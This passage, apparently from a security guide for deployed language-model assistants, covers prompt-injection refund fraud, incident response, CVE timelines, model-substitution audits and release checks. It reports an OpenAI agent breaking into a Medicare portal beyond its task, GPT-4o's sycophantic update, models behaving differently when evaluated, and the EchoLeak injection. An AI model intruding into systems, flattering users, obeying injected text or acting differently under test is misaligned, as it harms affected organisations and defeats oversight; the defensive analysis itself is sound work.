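A day with 80 refunds is more than four standard deviations above normal, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the calculation doesn't show whether the cause is a faulty batch of blenders or a false refund procedure that customers are sharing online.

Evidence from outside the model can help distinguish a rise in refunds caused by a faulty batch of blenders from one caused by an attack. A faulty batch would produce complaints about one product with similar serial numbers, and broken blenders would arrive at the warehouse. An attack might produce similar sentences from unrelated senders, refunds for many different products, or payments to new cards. The company should also check whether the rise began when someone changed the system prompt or the provider changed the model.

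A fixed set of test emails helps operators tell whether the system or its inputs have changed. If the assistant starts answering the same emails differently, something in the system has changed. If its answers stay the same while refunds rise, the cause is more likely to be the emails customers are sending. The test emails should look like real ones, because Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated and may behave differently in use.

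Slow attacks are harder to separate from drift. Many alarms compare today with the recent past, so an attacker who submitted two more false refunds per day each week might never trigger one, and after twelve weeks would be collecting 24 a day. Comparing each day with a fixed reference month would expose the rise, but it would also raise alarms as legitimate refunds grew with blender sales. An attacker can also use genuine drift as cover. A few dozen false refunds would be easy to miss during a product recall, when the company expects refunds to jump.

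In either case, the company may not learn the truth for some time. Rao and colleagues cite research that found correct labels for a deployed system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. The company might discover that a refund claim was false only when the customer fails to return the blender. Customers also adapt to the system. If they learn that the word "cracked" gets a quick refund, more of them will use it, and some will be lying. Whether that counts as drift or an attack depends partly on how the company defines fraud.

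### Logs, privacy and contracts that forbid storage

Investigating any of this requires records of what people wrote. The support assistant's logs contain customers' emails, perhaps including passwords pasted by mistake. NCSC and CISA tell organisations to treat logs as sensitive data and to protect their confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity matters because an intruder who can edit the logs can remove evidence of the attack. If the company uses a language model to search its logs, that model may also follow instructions injected through a stored email.

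Deleting names does not make a log anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details could let a third party identify a user even when the identifier itself reveals nothing. They also cite research in which automatic detectors of personal information missed most of the sensitive material in explicit conversations. Monitoring tools can report only summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic's Clio does. These summaries can reveal a wave of similar requests, but they omit the detail an investigator needs to learn what one attacker did.

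Another option is to store the text briefly and keep other details for longer, such as times, token counts, tool calls and alarm scores. Those details would be enough to trace the doctored web page or a stolen key, but they would be less useful against an attack that nobody recognised until after the text was deleted. In Lee's simulation, the median delay before anyone labels a distillation session is 90 days. With that distribution of delays, a 30-day limit would delete the text before the label arrived in more than 98% of the sessions that are ever labelled. Lee set those delays by hand, but a real investigation could easily take longer than a month.

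Storing a hash of each prompt would let operators detect exact repeats without keeping the text. It would not have linked the data-analyst prompts, because their wording varied and a small change gives a completely different hash.

A business customer may also negotiate a contract that bars its provider from storing prompts or answers. The provider can still run its classifiers while the text is in memory and, if the contract allows, keep the scores. But it can't search the text afterward for attacks it learns about later. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent a provider from sharing information with others who could use it.

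For the appliance company, a no-storage contract removes one place where customers' emails could leak. It also means that if someone stole the company's key, the provider could report how many requests the thief sent but not what they contained. The company's own logs would not record the requests either, because they would bypass its application.

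## How is a weakness repaired after launch?

Suppose a security researcher reports a weakness in the appliance company's support assistant. She says she attached a repair shop's leaflet to an email about a cracked blender, and hidden text in the leaflet made the assistant refund a more expensive order to a different card. The company has to check her report, stop further losses, repair the assistant, test the repair and tell the people affected.

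### From report to containment

A report of a weakness first has to reach someone who can act on it. NCSC and CISA advise organisations to keep channels open for security feedback and to give researchers permission to look for weaknesses. Researchers without that permission might fear legal action and not report what they find.

Staff then try to reproduce the attack. They need the original email and leaflet, the documents the application retrieved, and the system prompt, model version and temperature in use at the time. Even then, the model may respond differently on each run. If the attack works one time in 20, an engineer who tries it once will probably see it fail and could dismiss an accurate report. The engineer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once.

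Containment means limiting the damage before the cause is fixed, and it can start before staff have reproduced the failure. The company could send every refund to an employee for approval. At 50 refunds a day and three minutes each, that takes two and a half hours of staff time a day, which is tolerable for a week or two. Meanwhile, staff can search the logs for refunds to unfamiliar cards, since other people may have used the same trick. They also have to remove the leaflet from anywhere the assistant searches. If the application saves old emails for retrieval, the hidden text could trigger another refund weeks later.

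All of this goes faster if the company has prepared. NCSC and CISA recommend planning responses to different scenarios, training staff to handle AI incidents, and being able to restore a known good state. To restore the assistant, the company needs to keep old versions of its prompt, documents and settings. The agencies also want suppliers to give customers high-quality audit logs at no extra charge. The appliance company might need such logs from its provider to see whether anyone had used its key outside its application.

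### Which repair to use

The times in this table are rough estimates for a small company, not measurements.

| Repair | Time needed | Who can make it | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account or sender | Minutes | Provider for accounts, operator for senders | The attacker returns under another name |
| Withdraw or narrow a tool permission | Minutes to hours | Operator | The assistant can still write harmful text |
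| Change the system prompt | Hours | Operator | The model may not follow the new instruction |
| Update a guardrail | Hours to days | Whoever runs the guardrail | A reworded attack may get through |
| Patch serving software | Hours, once a fix exists | Developers write it; whoever runs the server installs it | Stolen keys and data stay stolen |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | Model provider | The attack becomes rarer but may still work |
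| Switch to another model | Days to weeks | Operator | The new model has weaknesses of its own |

Blocking the sender is quick, but it leaves the weakness in place and can punish a customer who forwarded the leaflet unknowingly. Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in attachments takes almost no effort, but it relies on the model's ability to distinguish instructions from facts, which is the ability that failed.

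Narrowing the refund permission works better here. Within a day or so, the company could add a rule that refunds go only to the original card, and then stop approving every refund by hand. A better guardrail or a more resistant model would still help against undeserved refunds to the original card.

AI companies have to repeat such repairs as attackers adapt. Anthropic reported that some attacks still worked after it rebuilt its weapons classifiers and after it strengthened its safeguards for browser agents.

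### Testing a repaired model

Unlike a software patch, a change to a model or guardrail usually only makes an attack less likely, so the company has to estimate how often the attack still succeeds. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that n trials all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row. A run of 100 failures is therefore weak evidence that the attack no longer works.

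The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate after a clean test. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials with no success | Chance of missing a 1% attack | Upper limit on the success rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |
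| 3,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

One success in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the attack's success rate to about 1.6%, from about 1% with no successes. Small tests are also poor at comparing versions. If an attack worked three times in 100 before the repair and once in 100 afterwards, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

Even if all 300 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be just under 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 300 emails would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The company has to choose its target rate based on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much harm one success would do. A 1% rate may be acceptable if the most an attacker can gain is a refund for the price of a blender.

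The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Running the same email 300 times at temperature zero may give nearly the same answer each time, so the runs amount to little more than one trial. Using 300 different wordings is better, but an adaptive attacker doesn't pick wordings at random.

Suppose 0.5% of all possible wordings fool the repaired assistant every time and the rest never do. A test of 300 randomly chosen wordings would find no failures about 22% of the time. An attacker who searched until one worked could reuse it and succeed every time. The statistical limit of 1% would still be correct for random wordings, but it would be almost useless for predicting this attacker's success rate.

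A retest therefore has to repeat the original attack and also have someone try to defeat the new defence. The company should add any wording that gets through to the fixed set of tests it runs after every later change. The tests also have to include honest refund requests, because a repair that blocks those may cost the company more than the attack.

### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

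Attackers can learn where serving software is weak from a published patch. In April 2026, the security company Sysdig timed one such case using a honeypot. The case, described in Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), involved LMDeploy, a serving engine that could fetch a picture from a web address in a request. The engine did not check the address, so an outsider could make it contact machines on its owner's internal network, a weakness known as server-side request forgery.

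| Time (UTC) | Event | Time until the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April, 15:09 | LMDeploy's own repository carries the advisory | 3 days 12 hours |
| 20 April, 21:16 | NVD creates the CVE entry | 1 day 6 hours |
| 21 April, 15:04 | GitHub lists the advisory on its main page | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| 22 April, 03:35 | Someone attacks Sysdig's honeypot | – |

Sysdig counts from the main listing because advisories in individual repositories are hard to search. The choice is reasonable, but an attacker watching LMDeploy's repository could have started three days earlier. Sysdig also set up its honeypot only after the advisory came out, so it would have missed any earlier attacks on other servers.

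The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, trying to obtain the server's cloud credentials, looking for databases on the same machine, and testing an administrative command that can disconnect linked engines. No attack code was public, but the advisory named the file, the parameter and the missing check. Sysdig thinks language models now help people turn such details into working attacks, though its account doesn't show that this attacker used one.

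infosecge's *lmdeploy ai inference patch window* reports a second case, in which Sysdig saw an attack on marimo, a server for Python notebooks, 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure. Two cases that one company observed show that attackers can move within hours, but not how often they do. An attack on a honeypot also doesn't show that anyone broke into a real organisation.

The cases still make monthly updates look risky. A flaw published at a random point in a monthly cycle would go unpatched for about 15 days on average, roughly 29 times as long as the LMDeploy attacker took to attack. Waiting for proof of attacks would not have helped either, because when Sysdig published its report, CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit did not include the LMDeploy flaw.

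An operator who can't update immediately can remove the input that triggers the flaw. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests stripping image addresses from requests or turning off the models that read images. It also recommends blocking the server's outgoing connections except to storage and logging services. A newer version of Amazon's credential service would have stopped part of the attack, because it requires a session token that the attacker could not obtain through this flaw. After updating LMDeploy to version 0.12.3 or later, owners of exposed servers should replace their credentials.

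### When the updater is the way in

Fast updating depends on a safe update mechanism. On 27 January 2026, Striga disclosed two flaws that made Ollama's updater unsafe. According to The Hacker News, the Windows program starts at login, checks for updates in the background and installs any waiting update the next time it starts. Only the macOS version verified an update's signature before installing it.

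An attacker who controlled the response to an update check could therefore supply a malicious program. By itself, this gave only temporary access, because the next legitimate update would overwrite the file. The second flaw made the access last, because Ollama saved the download to whatever folder the server's response specified. The attacker could place a program in the Windows Startup folder, where it would run at every login.

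The attack was hard to set up because the attacker had to control an update server that the victim's copy of Ollama would contact, for example by changing the setting that holds the server's address. The flaws scored 7.7 out of 10 for severity, lower than many of the server bugs described earlier.

Striga followed coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the developer time to fix it before publishing. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, took over coordination. The details were published after the 90-day period ended without a fix. Publishing an unpatched flaw gives attackers instructions, but keeping it secret indefinitely leaves users unable to protect themselves and takes pressure off the developer.

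Users could protect themselves by turning off automatic updates and deleting Ollama's shortcut from the Startup folder. But a developer who turned off updates on version 0.17.0 would have kept the memory leak that version 0.17.1 fixed. Upgrading by hand to 0.17.1 would have fixed the leak but not the updater, since both published lists of affected versions include 0.17.1.

Those lists differ on later versions. CERT Polska gave the affected range as 0.12.10 to 0.17.5, while Striga's co-founder Bartłomiej Dmitruk extended it to 0.22.0. Version 0.20, for example, is affected only according to Dmitruk. Until the lists matched, the cautious choice was to keep automatic updates off and install new versions by hand from a trusted source.

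### Does a model weakness fit the CVE system?

The CVE system ties each flaw to a product and usually to particular versions of it, so people can disagree over version numbers. An operator can compare an entry with its list of installed software to see whether any of it needs a patch. A weakness in how a model responds to text is harder to record this way.

EchoLeak is a useful test case because it was a prompt injection that received a CVE number. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot disclose internal data by sending an employee a specially written email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* describes how an attacker could make this more likely by sending a very long email. Copilot split the email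 into pieces, and each piece was another chance for Copilot to retrieve the attacker's text during ordinary work.

According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. The CVE entry appeared on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw (Dissent, 2025, *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts*).

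Microsoft's own entry, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, shows the format's limits. The affected-version field contains only a dash, and a tag marks the product as an exclusively hosted service, so a customer can't use the entry to check whether a particular copy is safe. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, while NVD scored it at 7.5. Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data, and NVD assumed neither. The scores don't account for how often the attack succeeds, which a tester would want to know first about a prompt injection.

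The flaw was also hard to classify. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cyber security institute (INCIBE), lists it as command injection, while Microsoft's current entry uses a broader category for injected text that affects a later program. Both categories come from ordinary software, where the usual remedy is to separate commands from data, a separation that language models lack.

The entry was still useful because it gave researchers, customers and journalists one name for the flaw and publicly recorded that Microsoft had confirmed it. Without such a record, a hosted service can change without customers ever learning that their data was at risk. EchoLeak also had a definite repair, because Microsoft could close the route through which an outsider's email could use Copilot to reach private data and send it out.

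Almost every language model shares Copilot's underlying tendency to follow persuasive text, and no version removes it. Attackers can reword an attack endlessly, so giving each successful wording a CVE number would fill the register with entries that no patch could close. A CVE therefore suits a flaw in how an application connects a model to data and tools. The model's own susceptibility is better described by a measured attack success rate, reported with the model version, the kind of attacker, the number of attempts and the date.

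By this rule, the leaflet attack on the support assistant would resemble EchoLeak, because the refund code gave the model too much freedom. But nobody else runs that assistant, so a public entry would help few people. If the company had bought the assistant from a supplier that sold it to hundreds of shops, the other shops would need to know about the weakness.

### Telling the people affected

NCSC and CISA encourage organisations to publish bulletins about weaknesses when the wider community needs them. People whose own systems or data are at risk need to be told sooner and directly. A 2026 intrusion into an Australian government website shows many ways this notification can fail. The intrusion involved an internal OpenAI agent that had no customers yet, so it was not a case of repair after launch, but a company running a public service faces the same decisions about whom to tell and when.

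The agent had been researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

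| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the first time staff looked at it | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| From the email to confirmation of the flaw | Five days |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office hearing of it | Nine days |

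OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, then waited about a month before reporting it by email. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to ask why government systems had missed the intrusion.

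The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. It described a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher reporting a bug might. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers such reports about other organisations' software, and allows OpenAI to inform bodies such as CISA in some circumstances. But this flaw had already led to an intrusion by OpenAI's own agent. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon later told the inquiry that staff had treated the matter as technical and contacted their technical counterparts.

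The email contained what Services Australia needed to start work. It explained that the agent could run commands on the server without a password, and that it had read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, but this did not rule it out, and Services Australia needed the server's logs to check.

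Waiting for more facts can be reasonable before a public announcement, since a mistaken one may alarm people or help other attackers. Delay is much harder to justify before privately warning the owner of the affected system, who may hold the missing facts. While OpenAI investigated, Services Australia was running a portal without knowing that it had a serious flaw. Kwon accepted this point, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying it is better to inform "even with partial information".

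OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. KBC reports that OpenAI added real-time alarms for unexpected internet activity during training, and then told the New South Wales government about a later intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. These notifications were voluntary, and Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying the industry had no clear standard for them. In November, Australia said it would make such reports mandatory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

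The appliance company could send its first notices on the day it confirms the leaflet attack. The owner of the refunded order needs to know that someone interfered with it, and the customer who forwarded the leaflet should know that her email carried hidden text. The repair shop may not know that someone altered its leaflet. In each message, the company can say what it knows, what it is still checking and when it will write again. It can keep the exact wording of the attack private until the new refund rule is in place.

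## What can a routine change break, and can customers tell?

The appliance company will change its support assistant many times after launch, mostly for reasons unrelated to attackers. It might add a paragraph about ovens to the system prompt or fine-tune the model on last year's emails. The model provider also makes changes, and the company may never hear about them. Any of these changes can undo a protection that previously worked.

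### Eight ordinary changes

| Change | What it can do to security |
|---|---|
| New model version | Alters which attacks work and which tools the model picks |
| Fine-tuning | Weakens refusals, or stores customers' emails in the weights |
| Lower numerical precision | Tips close decisions the other way |
| Edited system prompt | Drops a rule, or adds one that conflicts with another |
| Refreshed document index | Lets in a hostile document or a private one |
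| New serving software | Fixes known flaws but can bring new ones |
| Altered cache settings | Can let customers test for each other's prompts |
| Retirement | Can leave working keys and forgotten data behind |

The best-known evidence on fine-tuning is a 2023 experiment, described by Zhou and colleagues, in which Qi and colleagues jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on harmless data also made the model less safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so these results are a reason to test a fine-tuned model, but they don't show how much safety a current one would lose.

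Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's answers on another. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained a small Llama model on 1,000 programming examples, in a single pass. A statistical test could then usually detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages.

A new model version may also choose different tools. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offered models several tools that did the same job and recorded which one each model picked. All nine OpenAI models they tested had measurably different preferences. The preferences of one small Qwen model, given extra training in reasoning, were about 14 times as far from those of four related models as those four were from each other. Unlike the tools in the study, the support assistant's tools do different jobs. If one pays a refund and another passes the case to an employee,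 a new model version could start paying refunds in cases the old one would have passed on.

Providers quantise models to save memory and computing time, for example by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Gao and colleagues could often detect this from the outputs. Wimbauer and colleagues found that even with the same weights, a new processor or serving engine can change a yes-or-no answer when the two options are almost equally likely. The assistant's answer to "Does this email report damage?" could change in the same way. These experiments measured changes in output, not resistance to attack, so an operator has to test resistance separately.

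A few malicious documents can make a refreshed document index dangerous. In the PoisonedRAG attack, five malicious texts per question were enough to control about 90% of the targeted answers, even in a collection of millions of documents. New serving software can also introduce flaws. For example, an operator who upgraded vLLM to version 0.22.0 would have introduced the bug with oversized audio files.

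### Three changes that went wrong in 2025

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about other subjects. The incident was a security failure because, according to xAI, someone had bypassed its review process and edited the system prompt without authorisation.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too eager to flatter and agree with users. The update had gone through the normal release process. Some testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the test results looked good, and none of the release tests measured flattery. The case shows that a model's behaviour can shift without an intruder, and that a test suite can miss a change it wasn't designed to measure.

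In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in its serving systems had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two faults interfered with the choice of tokens, so an answer in English could contain a few Thai characters. These were also reliability failures, not attacks, but even customers who had asked for a fixed model version were exposed, because the faults lay in the systems around the model.

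### What the customer has paid for

Zhou and colleagues define service integrity, the match between the contract and what the provider serves and bills, by two conditions that must hold for every request x:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

amount billed = price(tokens actually used)

S(x) is the set of answers the service might give to x, with their probabilities, and M\*(x) is the equivalent for the model in the contract. D measures the distance between the two. The tolerance ε allows for harmless differences in rounding between machines.

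Switching to a cheaper model or quantising heavily can break the first condition, and overcounting tokens breaks the second. At an invented price of $15 per million tokens, a 400-token reply costs $0.006. If the provider bills for 480 tokens, the company overpays by 20%, even if the reply is perfect.

Customers can't detect either breach by reading individual answers, because almost any single answer could have come from the right model. The definition also depends on a contract that specifies D and ε. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covered service integrity from the customer's side.

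### Comparing two samples of answers

Model equality testing checks the first condition statistically. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Gao and colleagues measure the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average k(two reference answers) + average k(two service answers) − 2 × average k(one of each)

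The function k measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues count the positions where both have the same token. If the sources are identical, answers match across the two sets as often as within each set, and the MMD is zero.

Take a prompt with a one-word answer. The reference model replies "refund" 80% of the time and "exchange" 20% of the time, while the service gives each answer half the time. The chances of a match are:

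- two reference answers: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68
- two service answers: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50
- one of each: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50

The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

With only a few answers from each source, chance alone produces some gap. The tester can therefore pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recompute the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

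The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. With about ten answers per prompt and 25 prompts, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (each one model at one provider) at nine companies that served Meta's open Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and 11 of the 31 did. The answers from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each test cost less than $1.

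An endpoint may be flagged because the provider quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its decoding software, so a flag doesn't prove fraud. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the researchers did not share the work with any provider before publication.

The appliance company rents a closed model. The provider doesn't publish the weights, so the company has no trusted copy to compare against. If it buys through a reseller, it can use the provider's official API as the reference. If it buys directly, it can only compare today's answers with ones it saved earlier. That can reveal a change, but not whether the original model was the one in the contract. Neither comparison can check the token count on the bill.

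### What newer audits found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models in places where the official API is expensive or unavailable. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and audited three. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check that identifies models from their answers, and three more looked unusually far from the official model. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

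The differences affected safety in both directions. In one jailbreak test, a resold GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 for harmful answers, against 0.02 for the official version. In another, resold versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.67, against 0.90 for the official version. Even when the resold version scores lower, a company's security tests may not apply to the system it is getting.

Customers may not notice a substitute model in ordinary use. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to GPT-4o-mini on a set of difficult science questions (42.93% against 44.61%), but much lower on competition mathematics (3.33% against 14.44%). A support assistant that answers simple emails could probably run on the cheaper model for months before anybody noticed.

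Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on endpoints whose real models they knew. Equality testing missed 18.67% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the endpoints with no substitution. The identification method missed 5% and wrongly flagged 3%. The trial covered only three kinds of substitution, so the rates may not hold for others.

Hidden system prompts make text comparisons harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues left five models unchanged and added a system message that was blank (a single space), short or about 50 tokens long. Equality testing reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five with a blank message. A second text-based test, RUT, did so in eight. It ranks an answer from the service against about 100 from a trusted copy, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that RUT needs access to that copy's token scores.

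Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, compares tool choices instead of text. It offers the model equivalent tools in 20 situations, 50 times each, and computes the MMD of the choices. It gave one false alarm in the 15 cases and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When they tried the methods on nine endpoints sold through OpenRouter, equality testing accepted one, RUT two and AgentProv seven. Nobody outside the providers knows which models those endpoints ran, so these results don't show which method was right.

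Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the customer wants to know. An added prompt doesn't change the weights, so a test of model identity shouldn't flag it. But a hidden prompt that changes the answers by more than ε breaks service integrity as Zhou and colleagues define it, and a test of identity alone would miss that breach. Such additions may be common, since token counts suggested that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints departed from the model's official chat template.

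A dishonest provider can also mix real and substitute answers. When half the requests went to the real model, AgentProv no longer detected the substitution in either of the two cases tested. The provider would save less money that way, but could save more by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the real model. Auditors therefore need to keep some questions private and replace them often.

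### Evidence that the provider supplies

Statistical tests work from outside the service. With the provider's help, a customer can get stronger evidence about a particular answer. One approach is an activation commitment, a compact record of the model's internal numbers that the provider makes during the computation. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe one that works as follows:

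1. Once for every 32 tokens of the answer, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer.
2. It encodes their positions and values in a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes.
3. A verifier runs the contracted model over the prompt and finished answer. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens together.
4. The verifier compares its own 128 numbers with the record and accepts the answer if the differences are small enough.

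The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. Exact equality would be too strict, since two honest machines can disagree slightly. Ong and colleagues therefore compare the size of each number, as given by its binary exponent, and allow up to 38 mismatches out of 128. (Smaller differences have separate limits.)

| What the provider ran | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
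| The contracted model, on different processors or attention software | At most 28 |
| The contracted model with an added prompt | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, but a provider could still get around it by writing the answer with a cheap model and then running the expensive model over it once to produce a valid record. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was small, and slight fine-tuning or a minor prompt change is harder to detect than the changes in the table. *VeriLLM* (2025) objects that the check also relies on a trusted third party to re-run the computation. For a closed model, that party would need access to the provider's secret weights.

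With zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier checks a mathematical proof instead of re-running the model, and doesn't need to see the weights. Generating these proofs takes far too long for a support desk. According to Ong and colleagues, the proof system zkLLM would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a compromise for closed models. Some APIs return a summary of the model's reasoning with each answer, and the provider would put a hidden, keyed mark in that summary. An auditor who had seen the certified models during set-up could later help customers check the mark. But if separate systems write the answer and the summary, the mark authenticates only the summary.

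Billing needs a separate check. In a scheme called CoIn, the provider builds a hash tree from the hidden reasoning tokens so that a verifier can check the token count without reading every token. Zhou and colleagues report detecting inflated counts at rates of up to 94.7%.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equality testing | A trusted copy, the official API or saved answers | False bills, some quantisation, close relatives of the model |
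| AgentProv | The same, for a model that calls tools | False bills, hidden prompts that don't affect tool choice, mixed serving |
| TOPLOC | The provider's records and a verifier with the weights | Answers written by a cheaper model, slight fine-tuning |
| CoIn | The provider's hash tree | Some false counts |

The appliance company can do only the first two by itself. It could ask for the others in a contract, but a small customer may have little power to insist on them.

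### A release check for the support assistant

The company has much more control over its own changes than over its provider's changes. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. It also recommends versioned APIs and preview access, so that operators can evaluate a new model before they depend on it.

The check starts with pinning, which means using a fixed version. The company requests a specific dated model, where the provider offers one, instead of a name that always points to the newest model. It also records the system prompt, document index, tool definitions, permissions, guardrail and settings used with that model. ETSI recommends an audit log of prompt changes. A second person should also approve each change. If the company changes one item at a time, it can tell which change caused a problem.

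Before release, staff run the old and new versions on the same security tests. They start with the fixed set that the company has built up from earlier repairs, which already covers past attacks and honest refund requests. For a release, the company should add:

- new attacks aimed at the changed part
- requests for the system prompt and for other customers' orders
- attempts to make the refund code break its own limits

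The last group should produce no failures, because the limits are ordinary code. For the other groups, the company needs to set a threshold before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it is easy to excuse a slightly worse score on launch day.

The company can then send 5% of its 1,000 daily emails, or 50 a day, to the new version. If it mishandles 1% of ordinary emails, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, on the first day and 97% within a week. Staff still have to notice a fault, so somebody should read a sample of the replies.

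A gradual release is a poor test of security, though. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, the new version has only about a 3% chance of receiving one in that week, so the planned attacks have to be run before the release. Assigning each customer to one version is also better than assigning each email separately, because otherwise an attacker could resend an email until it reached the weaker version.

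Rolling back means returning to the recorded release, and the company should practise this before it needs to. But an old copy of the serving software may contain a flaw that attackers now know about, and an old document index may bring back a hostile leaflet or a customer's records that the company had agreed to delete. The company therefore needs to keep later security patches and deletions when it restores the old model and prompt. Rolling back also doesn't recover refunds the assistant has already paid.

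Pinning doesn't stop changes in the provider's serving systems, as the Anthropic faults showed. The company can save about 250 answers on release day and run an equality test against them each month. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A 1% rate cuts that to 11%, though the test will then miss more real changes. An alarm would justify repeating the security tests, but it wouldn't be enough to accuse the provider.

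A pinned version is also available only until the provider retires it. The company should start testing a replacement well before the announced retirement date, because it can't roll back to the pinned version after that. ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model.

### Disposing of the old system

ETSI requires whoever retires a model or system to involve the people responsible for its data, and to securely delete the data and configuration details. The support assistant has copies of both in more places than a reader might expect.

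The company should first stop new emails from reaching the old assistant and remove its ability to issue refunds. It should then revoke the assistant's keys at the model provider, the payment service and the order database. Deleting a key from the program isn't enough, because any other copy will still work. An old test server with a valid key is especially risky because probably nobody is watching it.

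A model fine-tuned on customers' emails may have memorised some of them, so the company should treat the model as customer data. The company should delete its own copies of the model and ask the provider to delete any copies it holds. The company can't delete the base model, which the provider's other customers still use.

The document index needs the same care. It stores each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that may look anonymous. Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that turned embeddings back into text close to the original. So the company has to delete the embeddings along with the documents, including any held by an outside database service.

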